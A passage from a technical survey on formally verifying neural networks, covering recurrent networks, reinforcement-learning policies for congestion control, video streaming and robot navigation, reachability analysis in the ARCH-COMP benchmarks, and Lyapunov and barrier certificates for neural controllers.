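Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag had proved that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. This requires unlimited memory, which a network can store in the digits of a single number. For example, if every input is 0 or 1, the rule

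hₜ = 0.5hₜ₋₁ + 0.5xₜ

stores the whole input sequence as binary digits, with the latest input first. After 1,000 steps, h can need 1,000 binary digits, but an ordinary 32-bit number has only 24 significant ones.

With finite precision, the network has finitely many hidden states and is a finite automaton. The problem is therefore decidable, because a program could in principle explore every state the network can reach. But a plain recurrent network with 32 hidden values of 32 bits each has up to 2^1024 states, or about 10^308, which is too many to enumerate in practice.

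A maximum length also removes the undecidability for ReLU networks, because the unrolled network is feed-forward. Even with a maximum length, decidability is less clear for LSTMs, which use sigmoid and tanh. Bollig shows that exact questions about networks with these functions can be written as statements about real numbers with addition, multiplication and exponentials. As of April 2026, whether an algorithm can decide all such statements was still an open problem, first posed by Alfred Tarski. This doesn't affect POPQORN, Prover or DeepPrism, because they only compute valid limits and may return "unknown".

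Finite precision also complicates proofs by invariant, because a network repeats its rounding errors at every step. If a developer rounds the exact weights in the rotation example, ±0.70710678…, to ±0.7072, each step enlarges the hidden state by about 0.013%, so the octagon is no longer an invariant. After 10,000 steps, the hidden state has almost quadrupled in size. A network that shrinks old disturbances, like the one with the factor 0.5, can tolerate small rounding errors if the invariant leaves some room for them.

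## Streaming and congestion-control policies: verification without a full model of the environment

A recurrent network passes its hidden state directly to its next step, while a policy's output affects its later inputs through an environment that often nobody can describe exactly. A verifier can still prove some properties of such policies, including two that were trained to manage internet traffic. Pensieve chooses the picture quality for each four-second chunk of a streamed video. Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data, which should be high enough to use the connection but not so high that packets get lost.

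Both networks are small. Aurora takes three statistics as input for each of its last ten rate decisions: whether the delay is rising, how it compares with the lowest delay so far, and the ratio of packets sent to packets received. One hidden layer of 48 neurons turns these 30 numbers into a single output. A positive output raises the rate, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged. Pensieve has 384 neurons and 25 inputs, including the download times of the last eight chunks and the seconds of video in the buffer.

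Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r for each step. Training looks for a policy that maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The training algorithm only has to try actions and observe the results, so a developer can finish a policy without ever having a formula for P.

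### Single decisions and whole runs

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, distinguish step-wise from multi-step verification. A step-wise property rules out bad actions in a given set of states. For Aurora, one such property is that the rate rises when network conditions are excellent:

for all x in X, N(x) > 0.

Here N is the network, and X contains every input in which the ten delay trends lie between −0.01 and 0.01, the ten delay ratios lie between 1 and 1.01, and no packets are missing.

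A step-wise property has the same form as a robustness query. The input set X is a box around a typical input, like the L∞ ball around a photograph, and the condition concerns only the output of one pass through the network. If a policy scores several actions, we can reuse the classifier's specification, replacing the photograph with a sensor reading and the correct class with the chosen action. Any tool from VNN-COMP can check the property without a model of the environment. The proofs for ACAS Xu were also step-wise.

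A multi-step property rules out bad runs, such as one in which Aurora never raises its rate although conditions stay excellent. Such a run wastes bandwidth, even though any single slow decision does little harm. Most tools don't address multi-step properties. Marzari and colleagues' overview table lists only three methods that do, although it leaves out the tools described next.

### Linking copies of the network

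Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, presented Verily, which they describe as the first formal verification framework for deep reinforcement learning. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems*, developed the approach further in a tool called whiRL. Both tools make k copies of the policy network, one per step, and pass them to Marabou, a successor of Reluplex. The solver then looks for inputs x₁, …, xₖ such that

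- x₁ is a possible starting state,
- each xᵢ₊₁ can follow xᵢ, given the action that the network chose at xᵢ,
- at least one of the states is bad.

Computer scientists call this bounded model checking. If the solver finds no such inputs, no run can reach a bad state within its first k states, but one might still reach a bad state later.

The second condition would normally require a model of the environment. Aurora's input is a sliding window over the past, so much of the next input is already known. If one copy of the network receives the statistics (v₁, …, v₁₀), the next must receive (v₂, …, v₁₁), where only v₁₁ is new. Ten successive inputs therefore contain 19 distinct sets of statistics instead of 100, or 57 numbers instead of 300. The solver can assign the new values freely within the limits of the property, except where the policy's own action affects them.

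The solver is free to choose how the connection reacts, so a proof holds however the connection behaves. Counterexamples are less reliable, because they may depend on a reaction that no real connection would produce.

A made-up policy shows why the window matters. Suppose it reads the last two delays, p and then q, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and changes the sending rate by p − q. We want to prove that it never cuts the rate by 0.6 or more twice in a row. A single cut of that size is possible, for example at (0, 1), so if the two copies of the policy had unrelated inputs, the solver could use (0, 1) for both and report a violation. Because the window moves forward by one delay, the inputs are (p, q) and (q, r). Two large cuts would need q ≥ p + 0.6 and r ≥ q + 0.6, so r would be at least 1.2, which is impossible, and this proves the property without a formula for how delays arise.

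A weak assumption about the environment can sometimes reduce a question about an endless run to a question about a single step. Kazak and colleagues asked whether Custard, another congestion controller, could stay forever at a rate far below what an otherwise empty link allows. On such a link, a constant rate produces constant observations. If the history is constant and the network outputs "no change", the next input is therefore identical, and the rate never changes. The solver searched for such an input and found none, in about a minute.

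### How the problem grows with the number of steps

Verifying a policy with 300 ReLUs, as many as one ACAS Xu network, over ten steps involves 3,000 ReLUs. In the worst case, the number of on-off combinations rises from 2^300 to 2^3000, or about 10^903. Landers and Doryab (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*, give the general rule that t steps of a network with n nodes raise the worst case from 2^n to 2^(t·n).

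Actual running times grow less regularly. For one property of Aurora, whiRL needed seconds for up to three steps, minutes for four to six, and hours for seven or eight. At nine steps, with only 432 hidden neurons in total, it had not finished after 24 hours. But it finished eight steps of Pensieve, with about 3,000 neurons, in roughly an hour. The starting states probably explain much of this difference. Pensieve's runs begin just after the first chunk, when most of the history is zero, whereas Aurora's may start from any history.

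All these times come from a single processor thread in 2021. Today's verifiers would probably be faster, but Marzari and colleagues note that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, so there is no comparison like the one for ACAS Xu between 2017 and 2026.

### What whiRL found

Eliyahu and colleagues obtained these results, where k is the number of copies:

| Policy | Property | Result |
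|---|---|---|
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, the rate does not stay the same forever | No violation up to k = 10 |
| Aurora | In excellent conditions, the rate eventually rises | Violated at k = 2 |
| Aurora | If at least half the packets are lost and delay is low, the rate falls at once | Violated at k = 1 |
| Aurora | If such losses continue, the rate eventually falls | No violation up to k = 8, no answer for 9 and 10 |
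| Pensieve | If downloads are fast, the quality does not stay at the lowest level | Violated for every k from 2 to 8 |
| Pensieve | If downloads are slow, the quality does not stay above the lowest level | No violation for k from 2 to 8 |

In the counterexample at k = 2, Aurora keeps lowering its rate to the minimum although nothing is wrong with the connection. The solver finds an endless run like this with finitely many copies of the network by looking for a loop, in which the last state equals an earlier one. Pensieve's states can never repeat because one input counts the remaining chunks, so Eliyahu and colleagues checked only whether its bad behaviour could last for k steps.

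The results apply to modified policies. Marabou could not handle Aurora's original tanh functions, so the team replaced them with ReLUs and retrained the network. Pensieve originally picked the video quality at random, according to probabilities the network produced, and the team trained a version that always picks the highest-scoring quality. Real systems may also include hand-written rules that override the network in obvious cases.

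### Proofs for runs of any length

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) extended whiRL with k-induction, which can prove a property for runs of any length. To prove that the rate eventually rises when conditions are excellent, the solver looks for k successive states, starting anywhere, in which conditions are excellent and the rate does not rise. If none exist, the rate must rise at least once in every k steps of excellent conditions. The two-delay example was a proof of this kind with k = 2. To prove that a bad state never occurs, the tool shows that no k-step sequence from any state ends in a bad one, and uses bounded model checking for the first steps.

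With this method, Amir and colleagues proved that Aurora eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions (k = 2, a few seconds) and eventually lowers it under heavy loss (k = 5, about 4.5 hours). The first result contradicts the table, where the same property fails at k = 2. Both results cannot be right for the same network and formula, because the counterexample is the kind of two-state sequence that the proof excludes. Amir and colleagues say they use the earlier formulation but don't explain the difference. The network may have been different, since the team trained several versions of Aurora, or the limits that define "excellent" may have changed.

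The proof for Pensieve, which took about 20 minutes, shows only that the network does not choose the highest quality after slow downloads. This is narrower than the paper's description, which is that slow downloads lead to a lower quality. The formula in the appendix also assumes that the last eight chunks all took equally long to download, and it covers download times from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds.

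The tool can also search for the strongest bound that holds. Aurora sometimes lowers its rate in excellent conditions, so Amir and colleagues used the tool to find how large the cut could be. It tests whether a cut of a given size is possible and halves the remaining range after each answer, so ten queries narrow the range about a thousandfold. Similar searches showed that several Aurora networks responded differently to packet loss, although their rewards were about the same. Some failed to slow down only if the loss statistics in their history varied by a factor of two or more, while others failed to slow down once losses exceeded a fixed level.

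A third system, DeepRM, assigns jobs to a computing cluster. Earlier checks had found cases in which it tried to start a job on a full cluster. Amir and colleagues proved that, with five identical jobs in the queue, DeepRM always ranks starting the second job above waiting, whatever the values of the cluster-load inputs. This showed that the earlier counterexamples were typical of how DeepRM handles such queues.

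### Choosing among 780 robot policies

Verification can also help developers choose between policies that look equally good in simulation. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained policies to steer a small wheeled robot to a target without a map. The robot has seven distance sensors, spaced 30 degrees apart, and can move forward or turn left or right by 30 degrees. Each policy's network has 32 ReLUs. The team kept 780 policies, 260 from each of three standard training algorithms, each with a success rate of at least 96% in training.

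For three step-wise properties about collisions, the solver searched for sensor readings at which the robot moves forward into an obstacle although it could have turned away. Three multi-step properties covered endless turning on the spot, either alternating left and right or in full circles of 12 turns. The turning angle equals the angle between sensors, so each turn shifts the readings by one place and adds one new reading, which again gives a sliding window.

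| Training algorithm | Policies that can collide | Policies that can alternate forever | Circle queries with a violation, of those finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 of 260 | 260 of 260 | 44.8% |
| Reinforce | 256 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 30.7% |
| PPO | 236 of 260 | 214 of 260 | 12.4% |

Only two of the 780 policies, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks. One required twice as much free space as the other before moving forward, so the team could also compare how conservative the two policies were.

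A policy can have a 96% success rate and still have these failures, because a violation requires only one bad reading among infinitely many. The solver does not estimate how often the robot would encounter such a reading, but the team did reproduce some of these failures on a physical robot. Gradient-based attacks found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations, so a developer who relied on them would have missed a third.

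The collision queries usually took seconds, the alternating queries minutes, and the 12-step queries hours. About 29% of the 12-step queries reached the 12-hour limit, even though 12 copies of the network have only 384 ReLUs.

### Extracting a decision tree

If the neural network is too hard to verify, a developer can replace it with something simpler. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train a decision tree to imitate the network. A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "is the ball left of the paddle?" and ends in an action. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

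1. Run the neural policy and record its action in each state.
2. Train a tree on these records.
3. Run the tree, and record what the neural policy would have done in the states that the tree reaches.
4. Add the new records to the old ones, train another tree, and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

The third step matters because a small mistake can take the tree into states that the neural policy never visited. VIPER also weights each state by the difference in expected reward between the neural policy's action and the worst action, so states where a mistake could lose more reward count for more. If the two expected rewards are 100 and 20 in one state, and 100 and 99 in another, the first state gets 80 times the weight.

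The resulting trees achieved perfect scores on their test tasks with fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth as many as an earlier imitation method needed. A binary tree of that size has at most 500 endpoints, so a verifier can check a single decision by examining each endpoint in turn.

Bastani and colleagues could prove more about a decision tree's behavior when they had equations for its environment. For a simplified version of the video game Pong, they had the equations of motion. The slowest ball needs at most 40 steps to cross the screen and return, so they used a solver to check whether the tree could miss the ball within that time. The solver found a case where it missed, and they fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer. They had no equations for the original Atari game, so they could verify the tree's robustness but not that it never loses.

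These proofs apply to the tree and not to the network it imitates, so the developer has to deploy the tree for them to hold. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that people cannot follow the larger trees by hand and that VIPER works only for discrete actions. Aurora outputs a continuous change of rate, which would have to be rounded to a few levels before VIPER could be used.

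### Certifying the total reward

Randomized smoothing, which has been used to certify ImageNet classifiers, can also certify whole runs of a policy. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021), the agent adds Gaussian noise to every observation before passing it to the policy. The certificate bounds how much an attacker can reduce the total reward by altering the observations.

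Earlier certificates for policies required every action to stay the same under attack, which is stricter than necessary. In Pong, for example, the paddle's movements matter much more when the ball is close than when it is flying away. Kumar and colleagues instead let individual actions change and certify only the final result.

The proof for classifiers does not carry over directly, because an attacker can watch how the game develops and adapt. Later changes then depend on earlier noise, and the altered observations no longer follow a shifted Gaussian distribution. Kumar and colleagues prove that adapting does not help in the worst case. No attacker with a total L2 budget B can do more damage than the worst case for one who spends the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. If the smoothed policy reaches a given reward with probability p when nobody attacks it, it still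 does so under attack with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

the same expression as for a smoothed classifier. Suppose a policy wins 95% of its games with σ = 0.2. Against an attacker with a budget of 0.1, it still wins at least 87%.

The budget covers the entire game. An attacker who changes every observation by an L2 distance of ε uses up ε√t in t steps, so a budget of 0.1 allows 0.01 per observation over 100 steps and 0.001 over 10,000. Long runs therefore weaken the guarantee, much as large images weaken L∞ certificates. The results were still useful on at least two of the four test tasks, Pong and balancing a pole, where the guaranteed average reward was higher than what undefended policies achieved under a practical attack.

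To estimate p, a developer has to run many games but doesn't need equations describing the environment. The certificate covers only altered observations in the environment where those games were played, not changes to the environment itself, such as a Pong ball that suddenly moves faster.

### Why the specification is hard to write

Policies have no equivalent of labelled images, so somebody has to decide which runs are unacceptable. Eliyahu and colleagues admit that their thresholds, such as a delay within 1% of the minimum, are fairly ad hoc. A proof for a 1% threshold does not establish the property at 2%, and a violation at 2% may not matter in practice.

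The solver must also account for dependencies between inputs. For Pensieve, download speed multiplied by download time must equal the size of the chunk, but Marabou could not handle such a product. Kazak and colleagues instead ran 160 separate queries per property, each with fixed download times, at about 40 seconds per query. They found violations, but the method could not have proved either property because it left gaps between the chosen times. The difficulty with DeepRM is that some inputs exist only to draw a picture of the cluster's load, so infinitely many combinations of input values describe the same load, and some of them trigger bad decisions.

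A reward function cannot replace a specification, because it measures average performance and can favour one requirement over another. Pensieve loses a lot of reward when a video stops to load, and Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that this is why it reliably avoids high quality on slow connections but can stay at the lowest quality on fast ones. More training did not make Aurora satisfy more properties. Those that the final network satisfied already held after the first of seven training episodes, and the others never held. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, point out that a verifier's yes-or-no answer cannot guide a congestion controller towards better behaviour, and train controllers with formal certificates instead.

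Some requirements cannot be stated without more knowledge of the environment. Whether the robot can reach its target, for example, depends on where the walls are. Amir and colleagues therefore checked only for turning on the spot, since a step forward changes the sensor readings in ways that cannot be predicted without a map.

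## Quadrotors and other controllers: verifying a policy together with its physics

An aircraft in free flight follows known equations of motion. With such equations, a verifier can work out how each action changes the next observation, and can check the policy and its environment as one system. Control engineers call the policy a controller and the thing it controls a plant. The plant has a state x that changes at the rate

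x′ = f(x, u), with u = π(x),

where u is the network's output.

One of the simplest examples is a pendulum that has to stay upright. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, use a version in which the angle θ from the upright position and the angular velocity ω obey

θ′ = ω, ω′ = 2 sin θ + 8u.

The network reads the pendulum's angle θ and angular velocity ω every 0.05 seconds and holds its torque u constant until the next reading. The angle starts between 1 and 1.175 radians, and the velocity between 0 and 0.2. A verifier has to prove that, for any such start, the angle stays between 0 and 1 from 0.5 to 1 second later.

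### Enclosing every possible run

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the system can reach. For the pendulum, it works as follows:

1. Take the set of possible starting states.
2. Bound the network's output over this set, with the same kind of bound propagation that verifiers use for images.
3. Enclose all the states that the plant can pass through in the next 0.05 seconds, for every state in the set and every torque within the bounds.
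4. Check whether this enclosure contains a forbidden state.
5. Take the enclosure at the end of the interval as the new starting set, and repeat until 20 intervals have passed.

If no enclosure contains a forbidden state, the property is true. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the enclosure also contains states that the real system never reaches. Tools therefore also simulate some runs to look for an actual violation.

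The enclosures are too large for several reasons. The bounds on the network are loose, the tool has to approximate curved terms such as sin θ, and simple shapes fit the true set badly. A tool can also lose track of how the action depends on the state. Take a controller that halves the state at every step:

next x = x + u, with u = −x/2.

If x lies between −1 and 1, the next x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. But a tool that stores only ranges adds the range of u, −0.5 to 0.5, to the range of x and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, its limit on the size of x is about 58, while the true limit is below 0.001.

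Better tools keep track of how u depends on the state. CROWN-Reach, which builds on α,β-CROWN, bounds u by linear functions of the state and combines them with a polynomial description of the plant's motion. CORA also describes its sets with polynomials. But some error remains at every step, and it can grow with the number of steps, as it does in a recurrent network.

Splitting the starting set also helps. In the example, cutting the range of x into two equal pieces lowers the limit after one step from 1.5 to 1. Four pieces give 0.75 and eight give 0.625. The amount of computation depends on how many state variables are uncertain, since cutting each of six variables into four pieces produces 4,096 boxes, and the tool has to track each one through all the steps.

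The competition's quadrotor has 12 state variables and a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Its three position coordinates and three velocities can each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and the controller has to bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and proved the property in 58 minutes. CORA proved it in 33 seconds, with no splitting reported. JuliaReach could not prove it for the full set, but succeeded when each of the six ranges was a hundredth as wide, which reduced the set to a trillionth of its original volume.

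### The ARCH-COMP benchmarks

ARCH-COMP is a friendly, unranked competition at a yearly workshop on continuous and hybrid systems. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a new advisory to a pilot. One category of the competition covers physical systems with neural controllers, but the controller must be a feed-forward network, which excludes recurrent policies.

In 2026, the tools CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach attempted 12 benchmarks. The table combines their results. "Decisions" is the number of times the network acts during the period the proof must cover.

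| Benchmark | State variables | Decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | Proved |
| Cart with rotating weight (TORA) | 4 | 10 or 20 | Proved for all three controllers |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | Proved |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 | 3 cases proved, 5 refuted |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 20 | Proved |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 20 | 1 controller proved, 1 refuted |
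| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Refuted |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | Proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Open |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 30 | Proved for both controllers |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | Proved only for a smaller starting set |

The tools settled ten of the twelve benchmarks, but the controllers are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Cart-pole is hard, probably because the network acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, making ten times as many decisions as in any other benchmark. CORA proved the property after shrinking each side of the starting set to 40% of its length, which leaves under 3% of the set's original volume.

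In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft has to keep its speed below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. This nonlinear specification is probably only part of the reason the benchmark went unsolved, though Sasaki and colleagues blame it. CORA's enclosure grew out of control even though simulated runs looked stable, and JuliaReach proved the same specification after halving the range of starting velocities.

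The collision-avoidance benchmark verifies the networks together with the aircraft's motion, which the ACAS Xu proofs did not do. Nine small networks, one for each previous advisory, issue advisories to climb or descend, and the tools track the aircraft for ten seconds. The original specification covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools fixed one rule, either always the middle acceleration or always the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. With the second rule, they proved that the vertical separation stays above 100 feet for the slowest of four initial descent rates and refuted this for the other three. A refutation does not mean a near mid-air collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing their horizontal separation when the vertical separation falls to 100 feet.

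Training affects these proofs as much as it affects proofs about image classifiers. One of the two navigation controllers was trained on whole sets of states, and the other on single points. CORA verified the set-trained controller in 2.3 seconds and the point-trained one in 412 seconds, while JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained one.

The result also depends on how the control loop is modeled. immrax's developers assumed that the network reacts continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds, and under that assumption the single pendulum violates its specification. For attitude control, the table of immrax's results lists the benchmark as "falsified", but the accompanying text describes it as verified.

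Progress has slowed since 2024. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) covered five tools and reported better results than the year before, with speedups of up to ten times. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) again covered five tools and found results similar to the previous year's. In 2026, with the same benchmarks and hardware, the returning tools solved essentially the same cases as in 2025. The main change was that JuliaReach became faster. For example, its time on the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

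A search for "reinforcement learning" will miss much of this work. Only the docking and navigation descriptions mention it, and at least five of the other controllers learned by imitating an existing controller. Marzari and colleagues' overview table for reinforcement-learning policies includes none of the four ARCH-COMP tools. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) found in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that earlier surveys were spread across certificate functions, reachability and cyber-physical systems, and they knew of none that brought these subjects together for learned robot policies.

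### Certificates for all time

Reachability analysis covers a fixed period, such as five seconds. To prove a claim about all future times, a verifier can use a certificate, a function of the state that reduces the claim to a condition on a single step.

A Lyapunov function V acts like a measure of energy. Let x* be the state that the controller should reach, such as level hovering, and let x⁺ = f(x, π(x)) now stand for the state after one time step. The conditions are

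V(x*) = 0,

V(x) > 0 for every other x,

V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some κ between 0 and 1.

With κ = 0.1, V falls by at least 10% per step, so at most about 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps, and the state must approach x*. For the controller that halves x, V(x) = x² works because the next value is x²/4. This inequality covers every future step, whereas the range-based calculation became useless after ten.

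For a plant in continuous time, the third condition becomes

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x),

where the left side is the rate at which V changes along the plant's motion.

A barrier function h proves safety without proving that the system arrives anywhere. The safe states are those with h(x) ≥ 0, and the condition is

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0, for some α > 0.

At the edge of the safe set, h is 0, so h cannot decrease there and the system cannot leave the set. The safe set is therefore an invariant, like those for recurrent networks.

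Researchers must first find V or h, and they often train a second network to do so. Marzari and colleagues point out that this shifts the verification burden to the learned certificate, which now needs a proof. If that proof fails, the controller may still be stable, because the certificate may be wrong or the bounds too loose.

### One query to a network verifier

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, turned the Lyapunov conditions into a single question for α,β-CROWN. They built V so that the first two conditions always hold:

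V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖M(x − x*)‖₁.

Here φ is a network and M is a matrix that maps only the zero vector to zero. Both terms are zero at x*, and the second is positive everywhere else.

The third condition has to hold only in the region that the proof covers, namely the states in a box B with V(x) < ρ. The verifier accepts boxes but not regions with such curved edges. Yang and colleagues therefore ask whether every x in B satisfies

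V(x) ≥ ρ, or [V(x⁺) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x⁺ lies in B].

The first alternative holds for states outside the region, so nothing more has to be proved about them. For states inside the region, V must decrease and the next state must stay in the box, which together keep the next state in the region. The controller, the physics and two copies of V form one large function, and the verifier bounds it like any other network, splitting the box where the bounds are too loose. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, show that the condition for barrier functions has the same form, with "h(x) < 0" as the first alternative. The function can also take disturbances such as wind as extra inputs.

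Earlier researchers required V to decrease throughout the box and then kept only the largest region V(x) < ρ that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues give an example with two state variables where x⁺ = 0.9x and V is the squared distance from the centre. The older method certifies a disc that fills 79% of the square box, and theirs certifies the whole square. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the older condition failed because an attack always found violations during training.

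### Certified regions and running times

Yang and colleagues trained the controller and V together, using gradient-based attacks to find violations, and ran the verifier once at the end. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) used certified training instead, in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*. Their guarantee had to cover the whole box, whereas an image classifier needs one only for small balls around individual inputs. They therefore split the box during training wherever the bounds failed, then gave the pieces to the verifier.

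The last column of this table divides the volume that Shi and colleagues certified by the volume of the box.

| System | State variables | Time, Yang and colleagues | Time, Shi and colleagues | Share certified by Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Path-following vehicle, larger steering limit | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 58% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 2.7 s | 8% |
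| Planar take-off and landing | 6 | – | 16 s | 0.9% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 1.0% |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 0.1% |

The certified regions also grew, by a factor of 16 for the planar quadrotor and 164 for the one with lidar. But the work still rises steeply with the number of variables. The verifier examined 12 pieces of the box for the pendulum, 154 million for the planar quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the lidar version. When Shi and colleagues did not give the verifier the pieces from training, it had not finished the lidar proof after 12 hours.

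An earlier program appeared to have verified a controller for the take-off and landing system, but Yang and colleagues found that the program had skipped parts of the box it was supposed to check. Once the error was fixed, the earlier training method no longer worked on this system.

The small percentages partly reflect the rounded shape of the certified regions. For a ring of linked units, *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) certified 87% of the box with two state variables, 30% with four, 6% with six and 0.85% with eight. A ball that touches every face of its box fills 79%, 31%, 8% and 1.6% of it in the same dimensions, so shape could account for much of the decline. An engineer who needs a guarantee for the corners of the box still does not get one.

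For continuous-time systems, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, extended α,β-CROWN to bound the gradient of V. On the systems they could verify, it was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear formulas. Their proof excludes a small region around x*, where some small violations are unavoidable because their training does not guarantee that V is exactly zero at x*. The proof shows that the system enters this region and stays there. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) also reports that bound propagation handles much larger barrier networks than solvers like dReal do.

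Splitting a box becomes less practical with every added variable, so some researchers use more of the problem's structure. In *Hyperlyve*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) use a ReLU network for V and list all the regions in which it is linear. The gradient of V is constant within each region, so only the physics is nonlinear, and V can be shown to be positive by checking its values at the corners. Their program lists the regions over 150 times faster than competing tools, and they used it to prove the stability of systems that leading verifiers could not handle. They also proved that the general problem is co-NP-complete, which means that a violating state is quick to check, but no known method always finds one, or rules one out, efficiently.

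Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, handled a full quadrotor model with ten state variables. They proved contraction, which means that any two runs of the system move closer together over time. Training the controller and certificate took less than ten minutes. One batch of 2ⁿ checks covers an entire region with n variables, so ten variables need 1,024. That number doubles with each added variable and would pass a million at 20.

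### Controllers that see through a camera

Few robots can measure their state exactly. The lidar quadrotor receives only six distances, and a second network estimates its state from them. Its eight variables are four for the true state and four for the errors in the estimate. The proof can include the sensor because a formula gives each distance:

distance = height above ground / cos(tilt − ray angle), up to a maximum of 5 metres.

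No such formula exists for a camera. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* describes the usual workaround, which the 2024 paper calls the state of the art. Researchers train a conditional generative adversarial network, a kind of image generator, to produce the picture that the camera would take in a given state. If G is the generator and z holds a few extra numbers that vary details of the picture, the controller becomes

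u = π(G(x, z)).

The verifier treats this as one network with inputs x and z. It has more layers than the controller alone, but only a handful of inputs instead of thousands of pixels, so the tool can once again split the input region. The specification is also easier to write, because engineers can express "stay on the taxiway" in terms of the aircraft's position but not in pixels.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applied this to an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. Earlier researchers had used generators to look for errors in single pictures, such as those of faces turned to one side. The paper's proof covers the closed loop, in which each steering command changes the next picture.

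The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. A real camera may capture others, and there is still no established way to describe mathematically every image a system might encounter. If the generator was trained only on dry runways in daylight, for example, the proof gives no guarantee for a wet runway at night.

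## Why the research concentrated on convolutional networks

The verified quadrotor controller has 192 hidden neurons, while the largest image classifier in VNN-COMP has 138 million parameters. The table compares the cases, and its last column gives the largest example for which anyone has obtained the stated result, sometimes for only a few inputs.

| Case | Network | Property | Environment model | Guarantee | Largest example |
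|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Fully connected policy | Acceptable advisory throughout a region of states | Not needed for single decisions | Proof | 300 ReLUs |
| Image classifiers, bounds and splitting | CNN | Same class after small pixel changes | Not needed | Proof | 138 million parameters, 18 chosen cases |
| Image classifiers with Lipschitz limits | LipNeXt, without convolutions | Same class within an L2 distance | Not needed | Proof | 1 to 2 billion parameters |
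| Randomized smoothing | Any classifier | Same class within an L2 distance | Not needed | Statistical | ImageNet transformer with a diffusion denoiser |
| RobustBench | CNN or transformer | Same class under a set of attacks | Not needed | None | Hundreds of millions of parameters |
| Digit, speech and text classifiers | LSTM | Same class after small changes at every step | Not needed | Proof | About 167,000 parameters, 4 steps |
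| Streaming and congestion control | Feed-forward policy | Behaviour over several decisions | Only the rule linking successive inputs | Proof | About 3,000 neurons over 8 steps |
| Quadrotors and other controllers | Fully connected policy | Safety or stability over time | Equations of motion | Proof | 12 state variables |
| VNN-COMP's vision transformers | Transformer | Same class after small pixel changes | Not needed | Proof | 76,000 parameters |

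Convolution explains little of this concentration. The largest verified network contains no convolutions, and neither did the early aircraft networks. Verified networks are smaller when their computation repeats over time or multiplies uncertain values. The difficulty of verifying such networks is therefore an obvious explanation for the concentration, but there are at least five others.

### Easier mathematics

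Lin and colleagues, who built the LSTM verifier DeepPrism, write that verification research has mainly dealt with feed-forward networks. They say the key challenge in verifying recurrent networks is the nonlinear activation and gate functions.

Unlimited sequence length is another difficulty. Many verifiers enclose a network's possible values in a zonotope, a set of the form

Z = {a + Aν : every entry of ν lies between −1 and 1}.

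Here a is the centre and A is a matrix. Zonotopes record which values vary together. If x and y both equal ν₁, then x − y is exactly 0, whereas intervals would allow anything from −2 to 2.

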